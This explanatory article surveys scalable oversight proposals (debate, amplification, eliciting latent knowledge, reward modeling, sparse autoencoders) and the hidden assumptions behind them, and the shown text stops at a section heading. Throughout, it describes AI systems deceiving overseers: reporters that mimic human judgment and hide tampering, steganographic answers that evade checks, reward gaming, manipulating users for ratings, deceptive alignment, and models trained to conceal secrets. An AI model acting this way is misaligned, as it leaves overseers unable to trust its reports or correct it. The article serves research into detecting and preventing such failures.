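# How alignment methods meant to scale to superhuman AI uncovered their own hidden assumptions

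## What it means for an alignment method to scale in principle

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. Most alignment methods in use rely on people to judge a system's outputs, which works only while people can tell which outputs are good. From about 2018 on, researchers proposed several methods for overseeing systems too capable for people to judge this way. A method is scalable in principle when its proposers can give an argument, beyond a record of past success, that it will keep working for such systems. Researchers have made this claim for debate, for amplification and the related problem of eliciting latent knowledge, for reward modeling, and for interpretability with sparse autoencoders. All four programs later ran into problems, usually with a condition that the argument depended on and most readers had overlooked.

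### The missing training signal

Training a machine learning model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its outputs by some measure. The source of that measure is the training signal. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where this signal can come from. In Go, a short program can count the score. No program can decide whether a car drives "well", but a person can provide the signal by demonstrating good driving or judging attempts. The paper calls tasks such as designing a transit system or managing the security of a large computer network "beyond human scale", because nobody can perform them alone or take in enough to judge an attempt. Observing how a transit system turns out would provide a signal, but each observation would take about ten years.

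Developers tend instead to pick a proxy, a measure that is easy to take and usually goes along with what they want. Christiano and his coauthors give the example of using user-reported satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. A system trained hard enough on satisfaction may keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

The problem is easiest to see in reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes to collect more of it. The system's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action, given everything it has observed so far. Video games have a built-in reward, but for tasks without one, such as giving legal advice, developers collect human judgments of sample answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments and score new answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback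 (RLHF) trains the policy to produce outputs that people, or a reward model imitating them, rate highly. If the people cannot judge the work, the reward model learns their mistakes along with their sound judgments, training pushes the policy toward whatever scores well, and nothing in the procedure detects the errors.

### Arguments and hopes

A developer can train a model on tasks that people can check and hope that its good behavior carries over to tasks they cannot. It may, but all the evidence for this would come from the tasks people can check.

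In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and might one day fool the cameras. Adding more sensors might keep working, they wrote, but that would be "at best an empirical contingency". They wanted training strategies that hold however far developers scale up their models. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit where they worked, says its researchers are likewise unsatisfied with an algorithm if they can see any plausible story of how it eventually breaks down. ARC acknowledges that researchers who hold to this standard may miss strategies that exploit some helpful structure in real models. It accepts that risk because a method that holds for human-level AI may fail soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to find another.

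Paul Christiano, who founded ARC and returned to lead it in 2026, guessed in *Returning to ARC* that there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control break down before broadly superhuman AI arrives. He added that even people who are optimistic about monitoring and control expect them to fail at some point, when humans relying on untrusted advice cannot recognize malicious behavior even if an AI points it out. Nobody knows when that will happen. His estimate implies that existing methods will probably last until broadly superhuman AI arrives, even without an argument that they will, so the demand for such an argument is best understood as a demand for insurance in case they don't.

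To argue that an alignment method scales in principle, its proposers tend to limit the job left to people so that it stays manageable however capable the system becomes, and then try to show that this limited job is enough.

### Debate

In debate, people only have to judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game in which two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the agent that gave the most true, useful information. In one example, the question is where to go on vacation. One agent, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one agent has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

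The full case for an answer is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, and the judge follows only one path through it. But if both agents play well, the path they pick is evidence about the whole tree, much as an amateur can judge from a single game which of two professionals is probably stronger. This depends on what Irving and his coauthors call their central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, they can hope that honesty is the winning strategy and that training agents to win also trains them to be honest. *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of the work, expresses the hope of aligned behavior far beyond the capabilities of the human judge. Beth Barnes, an OpenAI researcher who had worked on debate, described the aim more generally in a 2021 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, saying that an alignment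 technique should produce an overseer that knows everything the model knows.

The formal basis for this hope comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. One such problem is seating a hundred wedding guests, some of whom detest each other.

- **P** contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Checking whether a finished seating plan puts two enemies at one table is in P.
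- **NP** contains the problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check in polynomial time, given the right hint. Finding a peaceful plan may take the host forever, but if somebody hands her one she can check it in minutes.
- **MA**, short for Merlin–Arthur, is like NP except that the checker may toss coins and accept a small chance of error. Imagine a plan laid out so that any fault would show up at many tables; the host could then inspect a few at random.
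- **PSPACE** contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Suppose the host and a spiteful cousin take turns seating guests, and the cousin wants a fight. Can the host always prevent one? No single plan would prove it, because she needs an answer to everything the cousin might do.

Irving and his coauthors matched three complexity classes, each containing the one before it, to ways of training. Learning from answers that people supply corresponds to P, reinforcement learning on outputs that people can judge corresponds to NP, and debate corresponds to PSPACE. They proved that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play solves the problem in a debate with polynomially many steps.

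The proof is short, because it uses a known way of writing PSPACE problems. The answer to a question *q* is yes exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

is true, that is, when there is a move x₀ such that for every reply x₁ there is a further move x₂, and so on, with a quick check H coming out true at the end. Alice, arguing for yes, chooses the "there is" moves and Bob chooses the "for every" moves. If the answer is yes, Alice can meet anything Bob does. The judge only runs H. In the wedding picture, two experts dispute whether the host can always keep the peace by playing the seating game once, and a bystander looks at the tables afterwards.

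Counting primes shows how little the judge has to do. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2³⁰ (about a billion) and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is also false, and Bob picks out a false one. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After thirty halvings they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime. If Alice told the truth from the start, Bob cannot win.

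The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, and it replaces the human judge with an algorithm. Irving and his coauthors called the complexity results "analogies only" and left the question of whether people can do the judge's job to experiments. In their own small experiment, two programs saw a handwritten digit and argued over which digit it was by revealing six pixels to an image classifier, which acted as the judge. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9% of the time after a debate in which both sides had committed to a digit in advance. The debaters had more information than the judge, as a stand-in for the case that matters, where they reason better than the judge.

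### Amplification and eliciting latent knowledge

In amplification, as Christiano and colleagues describe it, a person splits a hard question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the results into a final answer, which becomes training data for the same model. To compare two transit designs, for instance, the person would ask separately about cost, usefulness and risk, and split each of those questions again. At first the model's answers are random and the person works more or less alone. Once the model has learned to answer easy questions, the person can use its answers to solve slightly harder ones, and the cycle repeats. If all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of that person. Amplification is closely related to debate, since computer scientists can define the complexity class PSPACE through either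 adversarial games or this sort of recursion.

"Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts" explicitly assumes that a person can coordinate several copies of a model to do better than one copy. The gain can be small, since even a team that does 10% better gives the model something to learn from. Experiments on five artificial tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network, showed that the training loop can work: the model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. But a hand-written program, rather than a person, split up the tasks, and the paper acknowledges that the results provide no evidence about whether people can split up real problems.

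Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is more a problem than a method, and ARC wanted a solution to it that scales. In ARC's example, an AI protects a diamond in a vault and picks its plans using a model that predicts what the cameras will show. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake and the model correctly predicts a reassuring picture, then something in its computation must reflect the swap. Christiano and colleagues asked how to train the model to report it. The owner would then only have to ask whether the diamond is still in the room and reject any plan that gets the answer no, without understanding how the theft would have worked. Training the model to do this is hard because people would label the answers wrongly in exactly the cases that matter. Christiano and colleagues did not promise a finished solution, but they required that any solution work in the worst case they could describe.

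### Reward modeling

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, split alignment into learning what the user wants, with a reward model, and learning how to achieve it, with reinforcement learning. They aimed to scale to superhuman agents, among other goals, and they numbered their assumptions, which is unusual in the field. Assumption 1 is that a system can learn the user's intentions accurately enough. They pointed out that most people learn what others want, and that machine learning has done well with other fuzzy concepts, such as how cats look different from dogs. Assumption 2 is that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. They conceded that this fails for yes-or-no questions, but thought it would hold if the user also asked for an explanation.

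Leike and his coauthors proposed recursive reward modeling for work too complex to judge directly. In this method, agents trained on simpler tasks help the user evaluate the next agent. For example, someone training an AI to write a fantasy novel could use assistants that summarize the plot and check the characters' development. The researchers compared the chain of agents to a proof by induction, with each trusted agent supporting the next, provided that errors do not accumulate. It was an open question whether errors would accumulate, and the researchers warned readers not to take the proposal as a plan guaranteed to achieve alignment.

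### Sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers try to read what goes on inside a model, so that its overseers depend less on judging its outputs. When a neural network processes a text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations. Each number belongs to one neuron, and a single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. A direction taken to represent one concept is called a feature.

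A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover these directions. It rebuilds each list of activations **x** as a sum

**x** ≈ **b** + Σᵢ fᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ

where **b** is a constant, **d**ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, and fᵢ(**x**) is how strongly that feature is active. Training penalizes errors in the rebuilt activations and also penalizes the total strength of the active features, so that only a few features are active at once. Bricken and his coauthors concentrated on a run that turned 512 neurons into 4,096 features.

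The case that the procedure scales rests mainly on its needing no human labels. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, called it a "scalable, unsupervised method". People or other models interpret each feature afterwards. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) had already suggested that if researchers could list every feature in a model, they might gain confidence that it would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a plain-language summary of the work by Bricken and coauthors, judged the next main obstacle to be "engineering rather than science". The following year, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models.

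This is the loosest of the four arguments. Cunningham and colleagues assume that activations are sparse sums of true underlying features, and cite results showing that this kind of training can recover such features where they exist. Those results don't establish that a language model is built that way, and Bricken and colleagues were agnostic about whether it is.

### Stated, tested and hidden assumptions

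An argument for a method can fail if any condition it needs is false. Authors state and test some of these conditions, as Irving and colleagues did for their central claim, though only with handwritten digits. They state others without testing them, such as amplification's need for people to be able to split up real problems. They leave others unstated, and a reader has to find these by asking what would have to be true for each step of the argument to hold. A hidden assumption is a condition the argument needs that its authors either did not state or stated without recognizing that it was doubtful.

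Whether an assumption was hidden is sometimes disputable, because some authors had named the risk early. Irving and his coauthors devoted a section to reasons to worry, including that people may believe whatever they want to hear and that a debate may run too long for a human to follow. Leike and colleagues wrote that reward gaming, in which an agent exploits flaws in the reward, was possibly the greatest weakness of their approach. It would be unfair to say they overlooked these risks, but a warning that judges may err does not identify which step of the argument fails when they do, or how small an error is enough to make it fail. Much of the later work supplied those details, so "hidden" fits some cases better than others, and each case has to be judged by the original text.

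An episode in which researchers uncover such an assumption has four parts: the claim that a method will keep working, the assumption on which that claim depends, the test that exposed the assumption, and the response. The test may be a counterexample on paper, a proof, or an experiment with people or models. Researchers may respond by repairing the method, narrowing the claim, or turning to something else, and a repaired method brings assumptions of its own.

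## Reasoned counterexamples: the report on eliciting latent knowledge

In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues published a report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) that contains no experiments or theorems. For each training method they considered, they tried to describe a possible world in which it would produce a model that gives false answers despite having the information to answer correctly. None of the methods was guaranteed to avoid this. They also cast doubt on two assumptions that much other work on overseeing capable AI depends on, including Christiano's own work on amplification.

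### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues call the vault of the earlier example the SmartVault. Its machinery can work together in complicated ways to stop a thief, but the owner doesn't know how to operate it, so an AI does. The core of this AI is a predictor that takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and outputs the footage that would follow. The AI runs many sequences through the predictor and carries out the one whose predicted footage people would rate best. It can therefore use plans that no person could follow, but a plan that puts a convincing picture in front of the lens scores as well as one that protects the diamond.

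Developers add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions in plain language. A truthful reporter would let people reject the bad plan.

The obvious way to train a reporter is on easy cases. Developers let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is crude, and people watch the footage and label what happened. Then a stronger AI takes over, and the developers hope that the reporter keeps answering truthfully when people can no longer check. Christiano and colleagues found this hope plausible at first sight, because the predictor has already had to infer what is happening, and translating that into words may be the most natural way for the reporter to answer.

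### Why the labels cannot tell two reporters apart

To test the hope, they had to say something about how the predictor works inside. They assumed that it uses a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show what depends on what, with probabilities attached. Given the values of some variables, one can compute how likely the possible values of the others are. One variable might stand for whether the diamond is in the room and another for the voltage on a wire. The predictor fixes the variables for the earlier footage and the actions, infers the rest, including any tampering it foresees, and reads off the later footage.

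In this test case, people also reason with a Bayes net, but theirs has different nodes. They watch the footage, look at the actions, infer what probably happened, and answer questions based on that inference.

Developers want the reporter to be a direct translator, which converts the predictor's nodes into the human ones. Suppose the predictor has a node for every point in space, recording what is there, while people have a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The direct translator searches the points for the diamond and sets the human node to match. The human simulator instead takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, works out what a person would conclude from them, and reports that.

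Write *z* for everything the predictor has inferred about an episode, *v* for the footage and *a* for the actions. Let H(*v*, *a*) be the answer that a person gives after seeing the footage and the actions, and T(*z*) the answer that follows from what the predictor has inferred. Then:

1. People supply the labels, so the label for every training episode is H(*v*, *a*).
2. The human simulator outputs H(*v*, *a*), so it matches every label.
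3. The developers included only episodes that people understand correctly, and in those H(*v*, *a*) = T(*z*).
4. The direct translator outputs T(*z*), so it matches every label too.

Both reporters therefore have the same training loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. They come apart only in episodes that the developers had to leave out, like the last one here:

| Episode | Person's answer to "Is the diamond there?" | Direct translator | Human simulator |
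|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in plain view | No | No | No |
| A robber takes it behind a perfect fake image | Yes | No | Yes |

If people mislabel even one training episode, step 3 fails for that episode, and the human simulator gets a lower loss than the honest reporter because it copies the mistake. The argument does not show that training will produce the human simulator. Gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network to reduce its loss, might arrive at either reporter. But the labels don't favor the honest one, so any guarantee of getting it has to come from something other than the labels.

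### Richer data

Christiano and colleagues organized the search for a guarantee as a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a test case and a bad reporter that the method might produce in that case. The builder must then either argue that the case is implausible or inconsistent, or propose a new method. The breaker must show that the model understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong, and that it knows this. The builder first proposed the easy-case method, and the breaker responded with the human simulator.

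Every label in that method is a judgment by someone watching footage. The builder's next idea was to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then supply the labels. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets the answer wrong, and the direct translator gets it right. But the breaker can describe a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer who checks all hundred. That reporter fits all the new labels and still fails when the AI exploits a weakness that no human would recognize, such as a fact about transistors that physicists haven't discovered.

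So the builder tries to improve what people understand, with AI assistants that run experiments, find arguments and explain the results. Debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling are all proposals for training such assistants safely. Christiano and colleagues assumed, for the sake of argument, that these proposals work as well as anyone could hope. Their counterexample is that people might still need far more computation to learn what the predictor knows than it took to train the predictor. Gradient descent can make any adjustment that improves the predictions, while people and their assistants have to proceed by steps they can understand, so there is no particular reason to expect both to reach the same knowledge with the same amount of computation. As an example, they compared a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could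 also explain why a given protein folds as it does. The second model might well take far more computation to train. They required a solution to ELK to add only a little to the computation needed for the original predictor, because otherwise developers would be tempted to do without it. Within that limit, the reporter may end up imitating well-informed people who still don't know what the predictor knows.

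The last idea of this kind was imitative generalization, a speculative method that searches directly for the change to people's model of the world that would let them predict best. If gradient descent is so much more efficient than science, perhaps people could adopt its results. The breaker answered that the best model for making predictions may have no node for "diamond" or "robber". People would then have an excellent model of the world but not know how to use it to find out whether the diamond is in the vault. Christiano and colleagues compared this to aliens giving people the source code of a simulated universe that contains humanity. People might soon recognize themselves in the code, but the researchers wanted a procedure for doing so.

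"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the term *ontology identification*, taken from earlier researchers, for the task of matching a model's concepts to human ones. It leaves open whether this task makes up 5% or 50% of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

### Penalties

A penalty on how the reporter works might separate the two reporters if labels cannot. Each penalty below seems at first to favor the direct translator.

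A penalty on complexity favors the direct translator only if translating takes a simpler program than simulating how people think. The human simulator has to contain an entire model of human thinking, while the translator needs only a dictionary, but the length of that dictionary depends on the predictor. Christiano and colleagues illustrated this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. The predictor tracks every cell. People living in this universe see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and think in terms of objects that drift, flicker or decay. To translate, a reporter must store the exact cell pattern of each object, and the storage grows in proportion to the number of cells. The rules people use to describe the objects ("moves diagonally at speed 1") grow more slowly. Once the patterns are large enough, the human simulator is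 the simpler program, and the penalty favors it.

Penalizing computation time runs into a similar problem, since looking things up in an enormous predictor takes time too. The builder has a better reply this time, because imitating human inference can also be very slow, and the direct translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made. The counterexample must therefore also assume that no training question is hard for the human simulator to infer but easy for the direct translator to look up. Encrypted messages, for instance, are hard to infer but might defeat both reporters equally. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that some clever set of questions would give the direct translator the advantage.

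Another penalty uses the order in which the predictor works things out. The predictor computes the footage last, so the penalty favors a reporter that can answer from earlier steps, since its answers are more likely to be based on the diamond itself. The breaker's counterexample is a robber who first hacks the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever notice. Once the hack succeeds, it is settled that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether the robber will take it. A reporter penalized for answering late can stop at that point and answer that the diamond is safe.

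The builder can also penalize a reporter for working with many different predictors. A reporter that translates what one predictor knows would be useless for another, while the human simulator needs only the footage and would work with almost any predictor. A bad reporter can avoid the penalty by checking a few details of the predictor before answering each question and giving nonsense if they don't match, so that it works with exactly one predictor. It has to store a description of that predictor, but the description may be short even if the predictor is large, just as a few physical laws govern a vast number of atoms.

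The most elaborate penalty compares the reporter's answers across many episodes. Suppose the predictor has learned that some innocent-looking action raises the chance of tampering to 49%, while people put that chance at 1%. The vault has a 1% chance of actually stopping the thief. After this action the diamond appears safe about half the time, far more often than people expect, and a person who sees it must conclude that either the vault worked or somebody tampered. The human simulator therefore reports each about 25% of the time but both together only 0.5% of the time, whereas independent events with those frequencies would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator's answers about the two events are independent, so a penalty on unexplained negative correlations would favor it.

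A bad reporter could respond by adjusting the human simulator's answers until the telltale correlations disappear. Adjusting them in the right direction requires learning where people's expectations are wrong, but the reporter might do this with little computation, by using a model only slightly better than the human one instead of the full predictor. Christiano and colleagues called this last argument "very far from watertight", and thought that some consistency check might still give honesty a large advantage.

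### The assumptions behind the failures

Most training on human labels assumes that honesty on questions people can check will carry over to questions they can't, and the early rounds made that assumption explicit. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long worked on AI risk, had raised the underlying problem years earlier, and Eliezer Yudkowsky had described essentially the same bad reporter. The assumption was therefore hidden only from people who had not followed that discussion. Christiano and colleagues credited this earlier work and added an explanation of why so many proposed fixes leave the problem in place.

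The assumption about assisted humans was better hidden. The 2018 paper on amplification said openly that people must be able to split up hard problems. The ELK report grants that they can, but finds that amplification also requires people and their assistants to be able to learn everything important that a model knows with a practical amount of effort. Debate and recursive reward modeling require this too when the AI being overseen has learned directly from data. The objection concerns the effort required, and ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest after the report, says explicitly that people could probably understand the missing facts eventually, given enough time or help.

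### The 2022 prize

ARC offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a training strategy that survived every counterexample it had published. The announcement listed nine features that a hard case might have. For example, the predictor may be arbitrarily larger than the human model, and there may be nothing people could do after tampering that would reveal it. Entrants had to handle a world with all of these features or argue that some of them were impossible. An entry could win without solving ELK if it forced ARC to think of something new.

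According to *ELK prize results* by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), ARC received 197 proposals in January and February 2022. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, totaling $274,000. Most entries explored ideas that ARC had already considered, and it had not expected so many to converge on similar ideas. ARC had a counterexample for each main family of proposals.

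The most popular winning idea was to train a reporter whose answers are useful to another AI. If two episodes have identical footage but only one contains a theft, the human simulator gives the same answer for both, while the direct translator gives different answers. Rewarding answers that vary more doesn't help, because a reporter can use the predictor's internal numbers as a source of randomness and describe a random world that fits the footage. But random answers should be of little use to anyone. So a second AI uses the reporter's answers to guess the predictor's internal state, and the reporter earns a reward when the guess is good.

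An answer can carry information that has nothing to do with its meaning. The reporter could encode the predictor's state in its choice of words or punctuation, and the second AI could learn the code. Entrants blocked this by allowing only a few possible answers and requiring them to agree with each other, so that the reporter couldn't make them up freely. ARC then had to assume a worse case, in which some facts about the world can vary without contradicting either the footage or the other answers. Its extreme example was what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The reporter could hide its message in its answers about such facts. Entrants could exclude questions about the moon, but whenever tampering is possible, the footage also leaves open whether it took place. The reporter could therefore also hide a message in its answer to the question people most need answered.

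Sam Marks won a prize for a different proposal, to require the reporter to be continuous. Suppose a robber raises a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the diamond in its place. This takes one second on the first attempt and half as long on each attempt after that. By the tenth, it takes about two thousandths of a second and happens between two frames, so the camera misses it. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, since nearly the same thing happened. The human simulator reports a theft on the first nine attempts and then reports that all is well on the tenth. Penalizing large changes in the answers when the world has changed only a little should therefore catch the human simulator.

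"A little" is hard to define. The natural measure is how much the predictor's internal state has changed, but the predictor might store its knowledge as sentences, and inserting the word "not" is a tiny change that reverses a sentence's meaning. A truthful reporter would then have to change its answer abruptly and would be penalized for it. One could train the predictor to represent the world more smoothly, but the world itself can change abruptly. A slight change in a ball's momentum can decide which side of an obstacle it lands on a few seconds later. The Alignment Research Center had not found any definition of continuity that avoids this problem.

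### How much a counterexample proves

A counterexample of this kind describes a possible world in which a method fails, so the method's proposers can't guarantee that it works however the model turns out. The counterexample doesn't show how likely that failure is, and ARC acknowledged that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". The easy-case method might still work on every model anyone builds.

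The natural objection is that the test cases are unrealistic, since no neural network is a tidy Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues replied that a method meant to work for any predictor has to work for this one too. They thought a realistic predictor was likely to do something similar to inference in a Bayes net at least some of the time, alongside much else, and they did not expect the added complexity to make honesty easier to train. They had also tried other simple test cases and found that similar counterexamples applied. Finally, they thought it would be strange for a method to succeed on messy models but fail on a tidy one where it is clear what an honest reporter should do.

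The first of these replies is sound, but it will persuade only people who want a guarantee. The others are reasonable guesses about real networks, but even if they are right, they don't establish the scale at which the method would start to fail. Christiano and colleagues suggested, as a caricature, that a method that fails on a Bayes net with a billion parameters might work up to a trillion in a realistic model, because most of a real model's parameters do other things. A bigger weakness is that the assumptions accumulate. The counterexample to the easy-case method needs very few. To answer the penalties and the prize entries, the breaker must assume that the predictor is enormous, has a short description, and shares no convenient structure with human thought, and that the human simulator is fast. Each of these assumptions is conceivable, but nobody has shown that a single trained network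 would satisfy them all.

The method also relies on judging what a model "knows", for which the report gives criteria but no definition. When ARC announced the report on the forum LessWrong, the researcher Ramana Kumar questioned whether a fact could be unambiguous if no observation could ever settle it. ARC replied that it had no precise definition, but that one can construct toy universes in which the diamond is clearly still there or clearly gone, even though nobody inside could ever find out. This is enough for the published counterexamples, but the lack of a definition would matter more if somebody proposed a method that failed only in borderline cases.

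Christiano and colleagues still had some hope for ELK. Several of their penalties seemed to defeat the simplest version of the human simulator, and the team was no longer sure that one fundamental difficulty lay behind the many technical ones. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. The search for a worst-case solution led ARC to a quite different kind of research, which the next section describes.

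### Experiments on language models

Later experiments tried to find out how often the problem arises in real models and how hard it is to overcome. They leave little doubt that models can hold information they do not state. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites work by Mallen and Belrose in which a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, could recover the correct answers from "quirky" models that gave wrong ones.

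Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to keep secrets. One gave hints about a particular word, such as "gold", without ever saying it, and another answered as if it knew the user's gender while denying that it did. A smaller language model, acting as auditor, then tried to guess the secret with the help of various techniques. Writing the opening of the model's reply for it, such as "My secret is:", and letting it continue worked best. Techniques that examined the model's internals also helped, but less. The results are encouraging for questioning models that conceal something, but the secrets were simple human concepts, and the auditor knew in advance what kind of secret to look for. In the hard cases of ELK, people and the model do not share the concept.

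In one family of prize entries, entrants proposed training a model to imitate a series of better and better evaluators and then asking it to imitate a perfect one. The Alignment Research Center objected that the model would probably learn to reproduce whatever process had generated its training data, and would behave badly when asked for an evaluator that the process could never have produced. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this proposal on small language models. A model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. Its reward for agreeing with a wrong answer depended on how suggestible the evaluator was, which the model could read from a label. The training never included an evaluator with a suggestibility below 0.5. When the researchers then set the label to zero, the model approved 21.6% of wrong answers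 on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels.

The average combines six training runs in which the model learned to respond to the label with three in which it stayed about as agreeable as before. In a companion test on political articles, labels raised the share of even-handed responses from 49.8% to 64.8%, but the original model had scored 82.0% before any training on slanted articles. So the extrapolation that ARC doubted can work to some extent, at least over a short distance and on questions that are easy to check.

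Other researchers have tried to do without human labels. *Internal coherence maximization* is an algorithm that searches for a set of true-or-false labels that fit together logically and that the model can predict from one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested it on a gender-prediction task where human labels were only 60% accurate on the test set. The model was capable of far better than human accuracy, but prompts that used the human labels did not bring out its full ability. The paper also includes a task designed to make the algorithm fail, in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The algorithm did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. Labels that fit together will reflect some concept that is prominent in the model, but that concept may not be truth.

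Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, studied this and also tested the ELK report's easy-case strategy. They trained a linear probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger and applied it to harder tasks, such as picking the correct solution to a math problem. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation lowered it by less than five for most methods. The agreement test is the closest these experiments come to a human simulator, because a character's belief competes with the truth. Nearly all the methods sorted a set of political claims by political leaning, although the prompt asked about factual accuracy.

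The easy-case probe did do well in one test, separating malicious computer commands from safe ones. It ranked a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one 87% of the time on a model with 70 billion parameters and 67% of the time on one with 8 billion, where guessing would give 50%. Canavan and colleagues also tried combining many probes, which was somewhat more robust but not reliable. The ELK report had recommended a related approach for practical use, which was to train a variety of reporters and take any single report of tampering seriously. That version remains untested, because the combined probes' scores came from weighted sums, in which the other probes can outweigh a single alarm.

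Canavan and colleagues ran their tests on Llama 3.1, a family of models from 2024, and newer models may do better or worse. They could measure the failures only because they had the correct answers. They point out that on a task where nobody has the answers, an inadequate method can go unnoticed until it fails catastrophically.

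## How the counterexamples changed the Alignment Research Center's program

By the end of 2022 ARC had no solution to eliciting latent knowledge, although Christiano had thought there was some chance of major progress within the year. ARC had narrowed its search to the top candidate in its 2021 report, which was to examine why a model's predictions fit together. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) confirmed that ARC no longer pursued most of the other approaches.

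Most of those approaches involved training a reporter. The surviving idea needs none.

### The reason behind a prediction

ARC calls the idea mechanistic anomaly detection. In the version that *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* described in late 2022, developers start with episodes in which they are confident that nobody tampered with the cameras. In these episodes the predictor keeps forecasting a very specific pattern, in which millions of pixels form a diamond that looks right from several angles and stays the same from frame to frame. The developers look for an explanation of how the predictor's computation produces this pattern. When the AI proposes a new plan and the predictor again forecasts a diamond on camera, the developers test whether the same explanation covers the new case. If it doesn't, they reject the plan.

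If the predictor simulates physics, the explanation might be that light bounces off an arrangement of atoms that doesn't change, so each frame resembles the last. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same but the atoms change, so the explanation no longer applies. It also fails if the robber feeds the cameras a film, because they no longer receive light from the diamond. ARC also considered a replica with every atom in the same position as in the original. Atoms in a diamond normally stay put because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but in this case an enormous disturbance happened to leave the arrangement unchanged.

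A real predictor would probably predict that the diamond will look safe for many reasons, and the training episodes might include unnoticed tampering. ARC therefore proposed a cautious rule. Suppose the diamond looks safe in 90% of the episodes because nobody tried to steal it, in 9.9% because the lock held, and in 0.1% because of tampering. The developers can't tell which reasons are bad, but they believe that the bad ones account for less than 0.5% of the episodes. So they consider every set of reasons that covers at least 99.5% of the episodes, and the detector raises an alarm if any of these sets can't account for a new episode. One set leaves out tampering, so a new case of tampering raises the alarm. Every set includes the lock, so an episode in which the lock holds passes.

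The rule can cause false alarms. If a billion equally common reasons make the diamond look safe and the tolerance is one in a billion, the developers can leave out any one of them, and the detector can't distinguish that reason from tampering. ARC thought this was manageable and worried more about novelty. If nobody attempted a robbery during training, a clever defense against the first robber is also a new reason for the diamond to look safe, so the detector may flag it. A second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, might help. A successful defense keeps the diamond in place, where both sensors register it, but a thief has to fool each sensor separately. ARC set this idea aside until it better understood what an explanation is.

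The method might also detect deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because doing so serves another goal, then misbehaves once it can get away with it. ARC hoped that honest and dishonest answers would come from different mechanisms even if both used the same parts of the network.

### Explanations that fall short of proof

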